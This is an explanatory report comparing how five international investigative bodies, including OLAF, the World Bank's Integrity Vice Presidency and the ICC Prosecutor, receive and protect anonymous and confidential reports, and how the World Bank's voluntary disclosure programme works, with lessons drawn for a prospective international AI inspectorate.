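# Confidential Reporting Channels at International Investigative Bodies

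## The five bodies and the path of a report

International organisations that spend public money, employ officials or prosecute crimes often learn of wrongdoing from people who saw it happen. Many run a confidential reporting channel (a web form, email address or hotline) that lets a source reach investigators without going through a manager or the local police. A source here is anyone who gives an investigative body information about suspected wrongdoing, whether an employee, contractor, witness or outsider.

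Five bodies have worked with confidential reports for two decades or more: the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, its French acronym); the World Bank Group's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT); the Inspector General of the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; the United Nations Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS); and the Prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Their experience is relevant to an international AI inspectorate, which does not yet exist but would check whether states and companies keep to an agreement on AI. The inspectorate would probably depend on insiders for some of its information, and would have to decide how to treat them.

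| Body | Founded | Whom it may investigate | Who may report | How it gets evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | 1999, by the European Commission | Firms and others handling EU money; staff and members of EU institutions | Anyone | Unannounced access inside EU bodies; checks at firms, with national help | Recommendations to EU and national authorities |
| INT | 2001, by the World Bank | Firms and individuals in Bank-financed projects; vendors; Bank staff | Anyone | Contractual rights to inspect and audit; staff rules | Exclusion from Bank-financed contracts; staff discipline |
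| Global Fund Inspector General | 2005, by the Fund's Board | Grant recipients, their suppliers and agents | Anyone | Access to grant records; right to demand cooperation | Published findings; corrective action or recovery of money by the Fund |
| OIOS | 1994, by the UN General Assembly | UN staff and the use of UN resources | UN staff and others in UN activities | Direct access to UN personnel, records and premises | Recommendations to the Secretary-General, who decides on discipline |
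| ICC Prosecutor | 2002, under the Rome Statute | Individuals suspected of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or aggression | Anyone | Willing witnesses; requests to states | Trial and imprisonment |

### Origins and powers

The fall of the Santer Commission, the EU executive that resigned in 1999 amid allegations of corruption, led to the creation of OLAF. According to OLAF's *25 years fighting fraud* (2024), the affair created demand for an investigative body with more power and independence than its predecessor, UCLAF. The new office stayed formally inside the Commission, but the *Commission Decision of 28 April 1999 establishing the European Anti-fraud Office (OLAF)* (1999) barred the office's head from seeking or taking instructions from the Commission or any government.

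OLAF has stronger powers at EU institutions than at private firms. *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), as amended, gives it immediate and unannounced access to the institutions' premises and data. It may copy documents or take custody of them, and may inspect an official's private phone if the official uses it for work and OLAF has reasonable grounds to think the contents relevant. A private firm has a duty to cooperate, but if it refuses entry, OLAF must turn to national authorities, who follow national procedure and may need a judge's authorisation. OLAF also obtains bank transaction records through national authorities, by submitting a written request that it has to justify.

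According to the Supervisory Committee of OLAF, the panel that monitors the office, OLAF can only recommend that others recover money, start legal action, discipline an official or change a procedure that invites fraud. National courts can admit its reports as evidence. A separate body, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), handles criminal cases over the EU budget. OLAF must report to EPPO any conduct that EPPO could prosecute, and must drop its own inquiry if EPPO is investigating the same facts, unless EPPO wants its support or agrees to a parallel administrative inquiry. These arrangements may change. OLAF (2026) announced in September that a Commission evaluation had found the regulation broadly fit for purpose, but a wider review of the EU's anti-fraud bodies, described in OLAF's *Policy developments*, is due to produce a Commission communication by the end of 2026.

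The World Bank traces INT, created in 2001, to its then president James Wolfensohn, who had attacked the "cancer of corruption" in a 1996 speech. The Bank's authority over outsiders comes from contract, since participants in Bank-financed projects must comply with its anti-corruption guidelines. According to slides by the World Bank (2025), the guidelines define five sanctionable practices (fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction) and set out the Bank's rights to inspect and audit. Because obstruction is included, a firm that hides its files from INT risks a sanction for doing so, even if nobody proves the original allegation.

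According to the World Bank's page *Integrity Vice Presidency*, INT investigates allegations and pursues sanctions, reporting to the Bank's president under the oversight of a committee of the executive board. Its role is close to a prosecutor's, since other Bank officials decide whether to impose a sanction. The best-known sanction is debarment, which excludes a firm or person from contracts that a development bank finances. The World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks enforce one another's debarments under an agreement that the World Bank lists among its *Integrity Vice Presidency* policy documents. INT also investigates fraud and corruption by Bank staff, under separate disciplinary rules.

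The Global Fund's Board set up its Inspector General in 2005, according to the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight (2017). The office answers to the Board and not to the Secretariat, the staff who manage the grants. The Board defined the office's remit in the Global Fund's *Charter of the Office of the Inspector General* (2022). It covers the whole chain of a grant, from the principal recipient (often a health ministry) to subcontractors, as well as those who sought the Fund's money without receiving it. Besides fraud, the office investigates human rights violations and sexual exploitation and abuse in the programmes that the Fund pays for.

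The Inspector General may read and copy any recipient's grant records and require people to sit for interviews. The office may visit the places where recipients keep those records only "as permitted under applicable arrangements", according to the Global Fund's *Office of the Inspector General* page. It has less freedom inside the Fund itself. To see Secretariat records that could contain personal information, such as emails or employment files, it must make a specific request, and the Fund's Legal Counsel then filters out what is irrelevant. OLAF, by contrast, has its strongest powers inside the institutions it belongs to. The charter also bars the Inspector General from imposing sanctions, so the Secretariat is responsible for recovering misspent money or dropping a supplier.

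OIOS is the oldest of the five. The General Assembly called for it in July 1994, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali established it that September in a bulletin to staff, the United Nations' *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994). OIOS is only partly independent. It works under the Secretary-General's authority, but the Secretary-General may not forbid an inquiry within its mandate, and can remove its head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. OIOS investigators need no prior clearance and have a right of access to everyone engaged in UN activities and to all records and premises. They send their findings and recommendations to the Secretary-General, so the head of the organisation in which the misconduct took place decides whether to discipline someone.

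The ICC Prosecutor is a different kind of body from all of these. States adopted the Court's treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and it took effect in 2002. A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the Prosecutor. The Prosecutor can also act on information from anyone, including victims and campaign groups, but judges must then authorise the investigation. The Court's jurisdiction mostly covers crimes committed on the territory of member states or by their nationals. The Prosecutor has no police force. Staff can talk to willing witnesses and accept documents, but they nearly always need a state to carry out searches, seizures and arrests. After a conviction, the judges can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases, and can order forfeiture and reparations to victims.

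### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is anonymous if the body that receives it does not know the source's name. It is confidential if investigators know the name, either because the source gave it or because they learned it another way, and undertake to restrict who else learns it. An anonymous source's safety depends mainly on what the source left out of the report, while a confidential source's safety depends on how the people who know the name act.

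Official texts blur the distinction between anonymity and confidentiality. The 1994 United Nations bulletin refers to protecting the "anonymity" of staff who report, but it sets out a confidential procedure in which designated officials receive the reports, protect the names and may release one only if legal or disciplinary proceedings require it and the source consents. The Supervisory Committee of OLAF tells the public that they can report anonymously, then warns that OLAF cannot guarantee anonymity after it passes a case to national or disciplinary authorities. Because OLAF cannot pass on a name it never had, the warning matters mainly to sources who gave their names and to those whose reports contain details that only a few people could have known.

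An anonymous report requires very little trust. Someone who doubts that an organisation can keep a secret, or who suspects that the investigators are friendly with the suspect, can still pass on what they know. But investigators may be unable to ask the source any questions. A two-way anonymous channel, which lets investigators and the unnamed source exchange messages after the first report, partly solves this problem. Even then, investigators will struggle to judge how the source came to know something, and they cannot call an unknown person as a witness. An organisation can also hardly protect someone from retaliation, meaning harm done to them because they reported or cooperated, if it does not know who they are.

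Sources must also give a name, or at least a means of contact, to receive some of the notices they are entitled to. Under the European Union regulation, OLAF must tell an EU official who reports suspected fraud under the staff rules whether it has opened an investigation. When an investigation closes, OLAF must normally also notify an informant whose information led to it.

Anonymity can also disadvantage the accused. The UN treats a knowingly false report to OIOS as misconduct, but that does little to deter someone whom nobody can identify. The EU legislature put the safeguard in the test for opening a case, which lets OLAF's Director-General act on anonymous information only if it amounts to "sufficient suspicion". This seems better than refusing unsigned reports altogether, since a signature does little to show that an invoice is forged, and a ban would silence the people with most to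 lose.

### From receipt to sanction

The five bodies use different terms, but a report passes through much the same stages at each: receipt, screening, investigation, finding, and then referral or sanction.

The way a body receives reports determines who can use the channel. OLAF takes reports online, by email or by post, in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and does not expect the source to have gathered evidence. The Global Fund Inspector General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists an email hotline and an online form in English, French, Spanish and Russian. These languages do not include Portuguese, the official language of Mozambique, where the Fund has grants. OLAF also receives reports from EU bodies, which must pass on any information about possible fraud without delay.

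Screening is the first assessment of a report for jurisdiction, credibility and seriousness, before any investigation begins. It stops a large share of reports. INT screened in two steps, according to the World Bank's archived *Integrity Vice Presidency* page. Staff first checked whether the complaint concerned a sanctionable practice in a Bank-financed project, then ran a preliminary investigation into whether it was credible and serious enough to pursue. The Global Fund's Inspector General generally investigates only reports that are credible, verifiable, material and within the mandate. OIOS may refer a report it does not investigate to another office or organisation, or file it for information, according to its annual report *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025).

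OLAF can decline to open a case at this stage even when the report is sound, because it may take its own resources into account. If it declines despite sufficient suspicion, it must send the information to the national authority or EU body concerned. When a member state or an EU institution requests the investigation, OLAF has two months to decide, and if it makes no decision in that time, the request counts as refused. The regulation sets no such deadline for a report from a private individual.

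During an investigation, staff collect documents and interview people, and the suspect acquires rights. OLAF must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. It must ordinarily give a suspect ten working days' notice of an interview, while a witness may get only 24 hours. Before it draws conclusions that name someone, it normally has to send that person a summary of the facts and invite comments. Fairness requires this, but a summary detailed enough for the person to answer may also reveal the source.

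Next comes the finding. An allegation is substantiated if the investigation found that the evidence supports it under that body's standard of proof. These standards differ widely. A World Bank sanction requires only that the misconduct more likely than not occurred, while an ICC conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could therefore be enough to bar a company from Bank contracts but well short of what a criminal conviction requires.

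The last step is a sanction by the organisation itself or a referral, which means handing a case or evidence to another authority, usually a national one, for action. The investigators have little control over whether that authority then acts. A referral can also happen earlier. OLAF may inform national authorities before it has decided whether to open a case, and it must report suspected crimes to EPPO before or during its own investigation. If a source writes to one office, several others may therefore hold the information before anyone has reached a finding.

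### Who the suspect is

OLAF, INT, the Global Fund's Inspector General and OIOS mostly investigate people whom their own organisations employ or pay. Those organisations can therefore withhold a job, a contract or the next instalment of a grant. For the same reason, the danger to a source typically comes from an employer.

The ICC can investigate people who control a state, because the Rome Statute gives heads of state and government no immunity before the Court. A suspect of that rank may command the police where witnesses live, and the suspect's government may hold documents the Prosecutor needs and decide whether investigators get visas. A source in such a case risks physical harm as well as dismissal. Witness interference, which means bribing, threatening or harming witnesses to change or stop their testimony, endangers the witness and can also destroy the case.

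The two situations overlap somewhat. The Global Fund's money often passes through ministries, and the European Union regulation on OLAF formally covers ministers sitting in the Council and members of the European Council, who are the national leaders themselves. But it covers them only for their obligations under EU law in those roles, and OLAF can only issue a recommendation at the end. An AI inspectorate with a mandate over companies and states would have sources in both situations, such as engineers reporting a private laboratory, who would have to worry about their employer, and engineers reporting a secret government project, who would have to worry about the government.

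## Anonymous reporting with replies at OLAF and elsewhere

OLAF accepted anonymous reports for years before it had a reliable way to reply to them. People could call a freephone number or send an email, but if they left no contact details, investigators could not ask them follow-up questions. OLAF's *New system to report corruption and fraud anonymously* (2010), which announced a new website on 1 March 2010, described this as a regular practical problem for investigators. To prevent abuse, OLAF also gave anonymous reports stricter preliminary checks than signed ones. A true but vague report could fail these checks because investigators could not ask its author for details such as which contract it concerned.

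OLAF also wanted to hear from more EU civil servants. Its acting head, Nicholas Ilett, said some were cautious about approaching the office over suspected corruption, despite their legal protection. OLAF hoped they would come forward more readily if they could start a conversation anonymously.

The website, called the Fraud Notification System, is a two-way anonymous channel, which OLAF compared to a "blind" letterbox.

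### How the Fraud Notification System works

A source starts by filling in an online questionnaire. On the home page of its *Fraud Notification System*, OLAF suggests that anyone who wants it to act consider a "secure dialogue" with the official in charge, and warns that it will ask for details it can verify.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the planned system in its *Opinion on a notification for Prior Checking* (2007). According to the opinion, the questionnaire had a free-text field, and sources could attach a file. They could stop there or register to exchange messages. If they registered, the system generated a username and they chose a password. A generated username has the small advantage of preventing people from revealing their identity by reusing a familiar one.

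A registered source returns to the website, clicks "Logon" and opens the messages to see whether an investigator has written. The investigator normally asks questions and the source answers them. Because all messages stay inside the system, the investigator doesn't need the source's email address or telephone number.

Several groups of staff handle reports inside OLAF. According to OLAF's current privacy statement, administrative staff in a quality assurance team record every message. Officials called selectors analyse some of them, and investigators from the two operational directorates pursue some further. The EDPS opinion describes the original design in more detail. Software set aside nearly empty questionnaires and messages that resembled ones staff had earlier judged irrelevant. A review officer who knew the language read the rest and sent the relevant ones to the head of the unit responsible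 for that subject. The head of unit chose an investigator, who checked whether the source had registered and could then open the exchange. At least two people therefore had to approve a report before anyone could ask its author a question.

OLAF records the date and time of each message, the language the source selected and everything the source writes in the questionnaire and in later messages. In 2007 it also planned to record the country of origin, which is not on its current list of recorded data. Recording staff, selectors and investigators have access to the data, and OLAF says it limits access to people with a legitimate need to know.

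OLAF may keep personal data for up to 15 years after it dismisses a report or closes the resulting case, although it promises to delete "improper and pointless" messages immediately. Under the 2007 plan, it would keep investigation files for 20 years and files on what it then called non-cases, such as matters that a member state was already handling satisfactorily, for five. The maximum has fallen for investigations but has apparently risen for reports that OLAF turns down. Old reports can be useful to investigators if a second source later names the same company, but keeping them longer also means more years in which someone might read the first source's report and recognise its author.

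OLAF may also pass a report to other EU bodies or to member states' anti-fraud authorities if the matter lies outside its powers, the information is too weak to justify a case, or the subject is not among its investigative priorities. Someone who wrote to OLAF to avoid officials in their own country could therefore have their report sent to those same officials, including any clues to the author's identity.

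### The 2007 data protection opinion

OLAF had to consult the EDPS because the system would process information about suspected offences. The Supervisor, Peter Hustinx, issued his opinion in December 2007, more than two years before the launch. He found no reason to believe that the system would break EU data protection law, provided that OLAF took account of a list of points.

To limit irrelevant information, the EDPS wanted OLAF to explain on the website what kind of information it could use, delete pointless messages, and keep irrelevant ones for as short a time as possible, never more than one year. It also wanted investigators to avoid questions that would lead a source to disclose things unrelated to fraud or corruption. Finally, the EDPS asked for a prominent link to the privacy statement. OLAF now makes users tick a box to confirm that they have read it.

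The main disagreement was over the rights of people whom a source accuses. OLAF had argued that it did not have to inform people named in messages it deleted as irrelevant. The EDPS rejected this as a general rule, because several investigators might read such a message and OLAF might keep it for up to a year. In principle, the people named had a right to know about the message, to see what OLAF held on them and to have errors corrected.

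This right puts the source at risk, so the EDPS set out exceptions. OLAF could delay telling the accused if doing so would harm an investigation or reveal an informant. Before letting accused people see their data, OLAF was to remove personal information about the informant, and it was to refuse access if the remaining text could still identify the informant.

The opinion also described weak legal protection for sources who did give their names. EU law had no framework for informants from outside the institutions. OLAF's policy was to try to keep their identities confidential until it passed the information to national judicial authorities. For EU staff, the promise of confidentiality came from a Commission communication, not binding law. The EDPS asked OLAF to protect informants throughout a case, as far as national court rules allowed.

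The EDPS did not assess the system's technical security in this opinion, but it had examined OLAF's security measures in general in a separate opinion and reached positive conclusions. In 2010 OLAF went much further, promising that "no one, either inside or outside OLAF" could discover who an anonymous user was. That may be true of the software, but it cannot be true of every report, because some sources will describe events that only they could have seen.

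### Other ways to report

All five bodies accept anonymous reports in 2026. They differ in whether investigators can then ask the source anything.

| Channel | What an unnamed source has to do | Can investigators ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
| OLAF's Fraud Notification System | Register, keep a username and password, log on again | Yes |
| INT's complaint form | Leave a working contact, preferably an email address | Yes |
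| Global Fund's web form | Keep an identification number and return to the site | Yes |
| OIOS hotline | Nothing, though OIOS would like a contact under an alias | Only if the source leaves a contact |
| ICC Prosecutor's OTPLink | Upload material through the anonymous portal | The ICC describes no means of doing so |

INT relies on ordinary email. According to the World Bank's guidance on reporting, INT will review complaints from people who wish to remain anonymous, but they must provide at least one reliable means of contact. The Bank suggests that people worried about privacy create an email account that only they can open and use it only for INT. Bank staff and outsiders can use the same form.

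The advantage of email is that sources can receive INT's questions without visiting its website. But they have to protect their own anonymity. Opening the new account on an office computer leaves traces with the employer, and linking it to a personal phone number does the same with the email company. INT also offers to treat people as confidential witnesses, which means it undertakes not to disclose information that may reveal their identity.

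The Global Fund's web form is closer to OLAF's system. According to the Fund's *Report Fraud & Abuse* page, a source who completes the form receives a personal identification number to check for updates and follow-up questions. An independent company manages the submissions and does not give the Inspector General the source's personal information. The online guide *OIG audits and reports* identifies the company as Navex, which also takes reports by telephone. A source may trust an outside company more easily than the organisation whose grant recipients they are accusing, but using one adds another place from which a report could leak.

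The Fund says anonymous reports need enough detail for its Inspector General to verify them independently. If the office cannot reach the source, it "may not be able to pursue the matter further".

OIOS has no comparable mailbox. Its *Investigations* page lists an online form, a 24-hour telephone line and a postal address. Investigators can ask an anonymous source questions only if the source leaves contact details. UN Women, whose cases OIOS helps to investigate, asks anonymous complainants on its own *Investigations* page to consider giving a contact under an alias, and elsewhere suggests a free web-based email account. With a little effort, a source can therefore create much the same arrangement that INT requires.

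Under the OIOS (2015) investigations manual, investigators encourage an anonymous source who has left an email address to reveal their identity. They must also explain the rules on confidentiality, the protection against retaliation and the difficulty of assessing anonymous reports. Knowing a source's name makes protection easier, but a frightened person may well stop writing if the UN's first reply asks for it. Under the manual, a report is not receivable if the source leaves no contact details and OIOS has no independent way to corroborate it.

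The manual also covers people who report on behalf of someone else. If a staff member passes on a colleague's account and OIOS cannot identify the colleague, it treats the report as anonymous and the staff member as a possible witness. The staff member might be able to relay questions to the colleague, but would take on some of the risk by doing so.

### The ICC's OTPLink

The ICC Prosecutor's office, or OTP, launched the web platform OTPLink on 24 May 2023. It replaced several older systems for receiving information, including submissions under Article 15 of the Rome Statute, which lets anyone send the Prosecutor information about possible crimes. According to the ICC's *2023 OTP Annual Report* (2023), OTPLink has one portal for anonymous users and another for authenticated users, such as member states.

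OTPLink is meant to gather evidence as well as tips. Users can mark an incident on a map and upload up to 1,000 files in one submission, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*, an article on the platform's first months. The platform also records how the prosecutor's office collected and handled each file, which helps prosecutors show that nobody altered it after it arrived.

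The office received 10,528 submissions in just over four months. In the year to October 2024 it received 74,803, or about 200 a day, according to the ICC's *OTP Annual Report 2024* (2024). The office classed almost 80% of these as general correspondence. The ICC (2025) reported that Article 15 submissions through the platform were still increasing. To cope, the office uses AI to help sort and summarise the material.

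The ICC's descriptions of OTPLink do not mention a mailbox through which staff could reply to an anonymous user. A sender could include an email address in the text, but would have to think of doing so. *ICC crowdsourcing evidence vs Duterte* reports that the prosecutor's office, on a separate web page for evidence about killings in the Philippines' "war on drugs", told people that it would contact them if it had more questions, but that it "cannot respond to everyone". The office can contact only people who have given it a way to reach them. Organisations have less freedom to stay anonymous. In January 2024, Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes* quoted the office as saying that an organisation could submit information if there was "an identifiable sender".

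The volume of mail probably explains part of this, since no prosecutor could hold 200 new conversations a day. But staff would need to question only the few senders whose material looked important, and in those cases the lack of a reply channel is a serious weakness. If an anonymous user uploads a video of an execution, investigators will want to know who filmed it, when and from where. Just Security warned that a state under investigation could run a campaign of false submissions, for example with images altered to replace one army's uniform with another's. Questioning the sender would be one way to catch such a forgery. Without answers from the sender, investigators have to rely on the file itself, other records and witnesses they find by other means.

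People can also be excluded if they can't read the language a reporting channel uses. OTPLink's interface was only in English when Just Security described it, although the ICC soon translated an explanatory video into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. OLAF's interface was initially available in four languages, but people could submit reports in any official EU language from the start.

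### How an anonymous exchange can fail

The simplest failure is that a source never logs on again. An OLAF investigator can leave a question in the mailbox but cannot alert a source who gave no other contact details. The Global Fund has the same problem. *OIG audits and reports* explains that an anonymous source must initiate any further communication.

The problem is made worse by timing, because sources are likely to check the mailbox soon after reporting, when OLAF staff may still be recording and screening the message. They find no reply, conclude that nobody is interested and do not come back. Navex, the Global Fund's contractor, gives anonymous sources a date to check back, which is an easy and sensible remedy, but OLAF's home page does not.

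Sources can also lose their login details. Crimestoppers, a British charity that takes anonymous information about crime and passes it to the authorities, runs a similar mailbox. According to its page *The Keep in Contact portal*, the charity cannot reset a forgotten username or password because it does not know who its users are. It also closes an account if the user does not log on within 14 days. A source who loses access can send a new report, but investigators may struggle to tell whether it comes from the same person.

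INT's use of email avoids most of these problems but makes sources less anonymous. As a compromise, an outside company could hold the source's email address, hide it from the investigators and use it only to announce new messages. Someone could still steal the address from the company or demand it, so sources should be free to decline to provide one.

The other common failure, which is harder to fix, is that the text of a report may identify its writer. Investigators need the kind of detail that does this. OLAF asks for verifiable facts, and OIOS may reject an anonymous report that lacks them. The Global Fund suggests that sources answer the question "Who else knows?" The answer helps investigators find witnesses, but it is also close to a list of the people whom an employer would suspect of making the report.

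Suppose a manager changes the scores in a tender at a meeting with three other people, and one of them reports it anonymously. If investigators then ask the company for the notes of that meeting, the manager has at most three people to suspect. This can happen even if the investigators keep every promise they made, and technical safeguards cannot prevent it. Attached documents carry a similar risk, because a file can contain its author's name or come from a folder that only a few employees can open.

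Two-way exchanges can increase this danger, since each answer adds detail. The EDPS advised investigators to avoid unnecessary questions in order to limit the collection of personal data, but this also protects sources. Investigators could also use the mailbox to ask which facts are safe to mention to the employer and who else had access to a document. An AI inspectorate would need this kind of conversation more than most bodies, because perhaps only a handful of engineers would know about a concealed training run.

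Someone might also break into the channel. The ICC (2025) reported a sophisticated cyberattack in June 2025, the second in two years, and said it had contained the attack. An intruder who copied anonymous reports could search the text for the same identifying clues as any other reader, though there would be no separate field containing the senders' names.

### The lack of figures on use

None of the five bodies appears to publish figures on how often its investigators question anonymous sources or how often those sources answer. When OLAF launched its system in 2010, it said only that "several tip-offs" had arrived during a test phase and that some had led to further investigation. It did not say whether any of those involved an exchange of messages. The ICC sorts its OTPLink totals by subject and type, without separating anonymous submissions from signed ones.

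It is therefore impossible to say how far OLAF's mailbox solved the problem that led to it. A mailbox is still worth having because it costs little compared with an investigation, and a source who ignores it leaves OLAF no worse off than an anonymous letter would. But nobody outside these organisations can tell whether most sources reply or almost none do, which matters when designing a new channel. If few sources return, email alerts might be worth the added risk, but if most do, a mailbox that holds no contact details would be better.

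## Voluntary disclosure by firms to the World Bank

On 1 August 2006 the World Bank launched the Voluntary Disclosure Program, which let firms that had committed fraud or paid bribes on Bank projects keep bidding for contracts if they confessed and reformed. The World Bank (2006) said it wanted to uncover corrupt schemes and patterns across its projects. A firm that paid a bribe has the accounts, contracts and emails, while an employee who reports one has usually seen only part of the scheme.

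INT, then called the Department of Institutional Integrity, ran the programme. Its acting manager, Pascale Dubois, said in a World Bank blog post from launch week, *Voluntary disclosure to fight corruption*, that the Bank had worked with pilot firms for two years before the launch.

### The terms

Firms, charities and individuals could apply, unless the Bank was already investigating them. In International Government Contractor, Dubois and Jason Matechak, a lawyer in private practice, described a stricter rule that excluded companies under active investigation in any relevant jurisdiction. Applicants gave details of their corporate structure, past investigations and any ties to Bank staff. The Bank then met them to discuss the terms, which it generally refused to negotiate.

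The World Bank's *Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) Terms & Conditions* give a firm 30 days after signing to list every Bank-related contract that it signed or had in effect during the previous five years. Once the Bank approves the list, the firm has 60 days to label each contract as tainted or untainted by misconduct. The Bank then has 90 days to check the contracts labeled untainted, at its own expense, and can reclassify them. Without this check, a firm could disclose minor bribes while concealing a major one.

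The firm investigates the contracts affected by misconduct at its own expense, following a plan that the Bank has approved, and normally has six months to do so. It must preserve relevant documents and interview current and former staff, agents and contractors who may know about the misconduct. An employee who had confidentially reported the same misconduct to INT could therefore face questions from their employer's investigators.

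The firm must give the Bank everything relevant, including the names of people who took part or helped. The Bank, or an investigator it hires, then has a year to verify the firm's report. It starts with no more than 30% of the tainted contracts and examines others if the results do not satisfy it. The firm pays the Bank's outside costs. According to the International Government Contractor article, the Bank could offer technical help to participants with up to 50 employees.

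The firm also needs a compliance programme, meaning internal rules and controls against misconduct, and the Bank can order changes to it. After the verification, the firm hires an independent monitor, acceptable to the Bank, to carry out three annual reviews. The monitor has access to files, sites and employees, and sends each report to the Bank and the firm at the same time. If the Bank has reasonable grounds to suspect new misconduct, it can order unannounced visits. The firm can't dismiss the monitor without the Bank's consent, or give the monitor other work until two years after the monitoring ends.

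The agreement normally expires two years after the last monitoring report. If every stage takes its full standard time, a firm spends about seven years under the terms.

In return, the Bank does not sanction the firm for the past misconduct it disclosed, although the Bank can still use any contractual remedies. The Bank also keeps the firm's participation secret. Outside INT, only the Bank's president and the two sides' lawyers may normally know about it, with exceptions such as a legal duty to disclose.

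The Bank can still use the information and may pass it to a member country, normally after giving the firm 14 days' notice. It must use its "best efforts" to prevent anyone from identifying the firm or its staff as the source, but an official who took only one bribe on a project will easily guess who reported it. The terms acknowledge that misuse of the information could put the firm's staff in danger and that the Bank cannot offer them witness protection.

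A firm that breaks an important term faces a mandatory ten-year debarment. Grounds include new misconduct, withholding information and failing to run the compliance programme. The firm first has 30 days to defend itself or propose a remedy, and a separate sanctioning body makes the final decision. If an employee breaks the firm's rules for personal gain and hides it, the firm is not debarred as long as it tells the Bank and takes appropriate action once it finds out.

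### Results and current status

Early participants described bribery at every stage of a project. Dubois said in an interview in CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program* that companies had paid to win contracts, have them amended and receive the money they were owed. The bribes included cash, luxury travel, sports utility vehicles and schooling for officials' children. The Bank gave governments the names of officials who had taken bribes, and could suspend projects if a government took no meaningful action.

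It is unclear how many firms joined. The CorpWatch article mentioned only a "healthy" number, and the Bank's terms and sanctions rules give no count.

It is also unclear whether the programme still admits firms in 2026. The World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) still protects participants' evidence and punishes breaches. According to the Bank's *Sanctions System* page, the procedures of its guarantee agency, MIGA, revised in February 2026, also punish breaches. But the same page lists the programme's terms only as a background document, and INT's list of policy documents omits them.

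The rules would have to cover the voluntary disclosure programme even if it had closed, because the Bank can bring a case for up to ten years after a firm's agreement ends. A firm that signed an agreement in 2010 and was bound by its terms for seven years could face a case until 2027. The Bank seems to have stopped promoting the programme but may not have abolished it.

### Why a firm might report itself

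Suppose a firm has paid a bribe and earns $10 million a year in profit from Bank contracts (all figures here are invented). If the Bank catches it, the firm expects a three-year debarment, which would cost it $30 million. It puts the chance of being caught at 10%, so the expected cost of silence is $3 million. Disclosure would cost $5 million for lawyers, investigators and the monitor, so the firm would expect to save money by staying silent.

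Disclosure has a lower expected cost than staying silent when the chance of detection exceeds the cost of disclosure divided by the loss from debarment. With a disclosure cost of $5 million and a debarment loss of $30 million, that threshold is about 17%.

Now suppose an employee knows about the bribe and might report it through INT's complaint form. The firm estimates a 30% chance that the employee reports and the Bank catches the firm as a result, in addition to the original 10% risk. The chance of avoiding both is 90% × 70%, or 63%, so the firm's total risk is 37% and it should disclose.

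A rival that took part in the same scheme is an even greater threat, because if it joined the programme, it would have to tell the Bank what it knows about other firms. Suppose this would raise the first firm's risk to 80%.

| Situation | Chance that the Bank catches the firm | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is likely to report | 10% | $3 million | $5 million |
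| An employee may report | 37% | $11.1 million | $5 million |
| A rival has already reported | 80% | $24 million | $5 million |

Suspecting that its rival will report first can be enough to make the firm confess. If the firm puts the probability of that at *q*, its total risk is 10% + 70% × *q*, which passes the 17% threshold when *q* is a little under 10%. The rival can make the same calculation, so both firms might confess out of mutual suspicion, even though they would have saved money if both had kept quiet.

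Firms already under investigation cannot join the World Bank's voluntary disclosure programme, which gives other firms a reason to come forward early. Without this rule, a firm could wait for the first letter from the Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) and then disclose, when the Bank would learn less from the disclosure. The programme also works better if employees can report misconduct safely, because a firm that can frighten its staff into silence has less reason to come forward.

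The $5 million excludes some risks of disclosure. A participant could still face prosecution under national law. If it breaks the terms, it also faces the ten-year penalty, which would cost this firm $100 million in lost profit. A 5% chance of that would add $5 million to the expected cost of disclosure, doubling it. A company with thousands of staff in countries where officials expect bribes might reasonably decide not to join.

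The incentive to disclose also depends on how much the firm values Bank contracts. An AI inspectorate would need to control something companies want, such as access to chips or markets, before it could offer much in exchange for a confession.

### Settlements after an investigation has begun

A firm that INT is already investigating can still cooperate by negotiating a settlement. INT offers this option to every firm or person it accuses, according to *The World Bank's Sanctions System* (Dubois, Fielder and colleagues, 2018). Dubois was by then head of INT. The two sides can settle at any time before the Bank's final decision on the case.

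The firm agrees to cooperate, to give INT information for use in other cases, and to introduce or improve a compliance programme. In return, it receives a lighter sanction and knows the outcome in advance. The Bank's General Counsel reviews the draft agreement. The Suspension and Debarment Officer, who makes the first decision in sanctions cases, then checks that the firm signed freely and that the terms do not clearly violate the sanctions rules.

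Settlements are much less secret than voluntary disclosure, since the Bank names every party it sanctions and publishes the sanction. *Forget Me Not*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, found that the vast majority of settlements still led to a period of debarment. A few firms instead receive a conditional non-debarment, which lets them keep bidding if they meet certain conditions. All five that the Bank agreed to in its 2018 financial year came from settlements.

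The Bank's rules also allow a settlement that postpones the case while the firm meets agreed conditions. If the firm complies, the case normally closes. Otherwise it resumes where it stopped, without the automatic ten-year debarment that a participant in the disclosure programme would face for breaking its terms.

Settlements are now a routine part of INT's work, making up about half of the matters it sent forward in the year to June 2025. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) reports 19 sanctions cases submitted that year and gives both 19 and 20 as the number of settlements.

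But a generous settlement policy can discourage firms from coming forward early. Suppose the firm in the example, with its 37% risk, expects to settle for a one-year debarment if the Bank catches it. It would lose $10 million in profit and pay perhaps $2 million for compliance work. The expected cost of silence falls from $11.1 million to about $4.4 million (37% of $12 million). That is less than the $5 million cost of disclosure, so the firm would do better to wait.

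A voluntary disclosure can reveal a case that INT would have missed, whereas a settlement starts from one it has already found. The advantage of a settlement is that INT can compare the firm's account with evidence it gathered independently.

### The objection that wrongdoers escape

The main objection to the disclosure programme was that a company could pay bribes and then keep its contracts and reputation. The honest competitors it had beaten might never find out why they lost. Beatrice Edwards of the Government Accountability Project, a campaign group, told CorpWatch that the programme was useful but rested on "questionable legal principles". She pointed out that countries were still repaying, with interest, the loans for projects these firms had corrupted.

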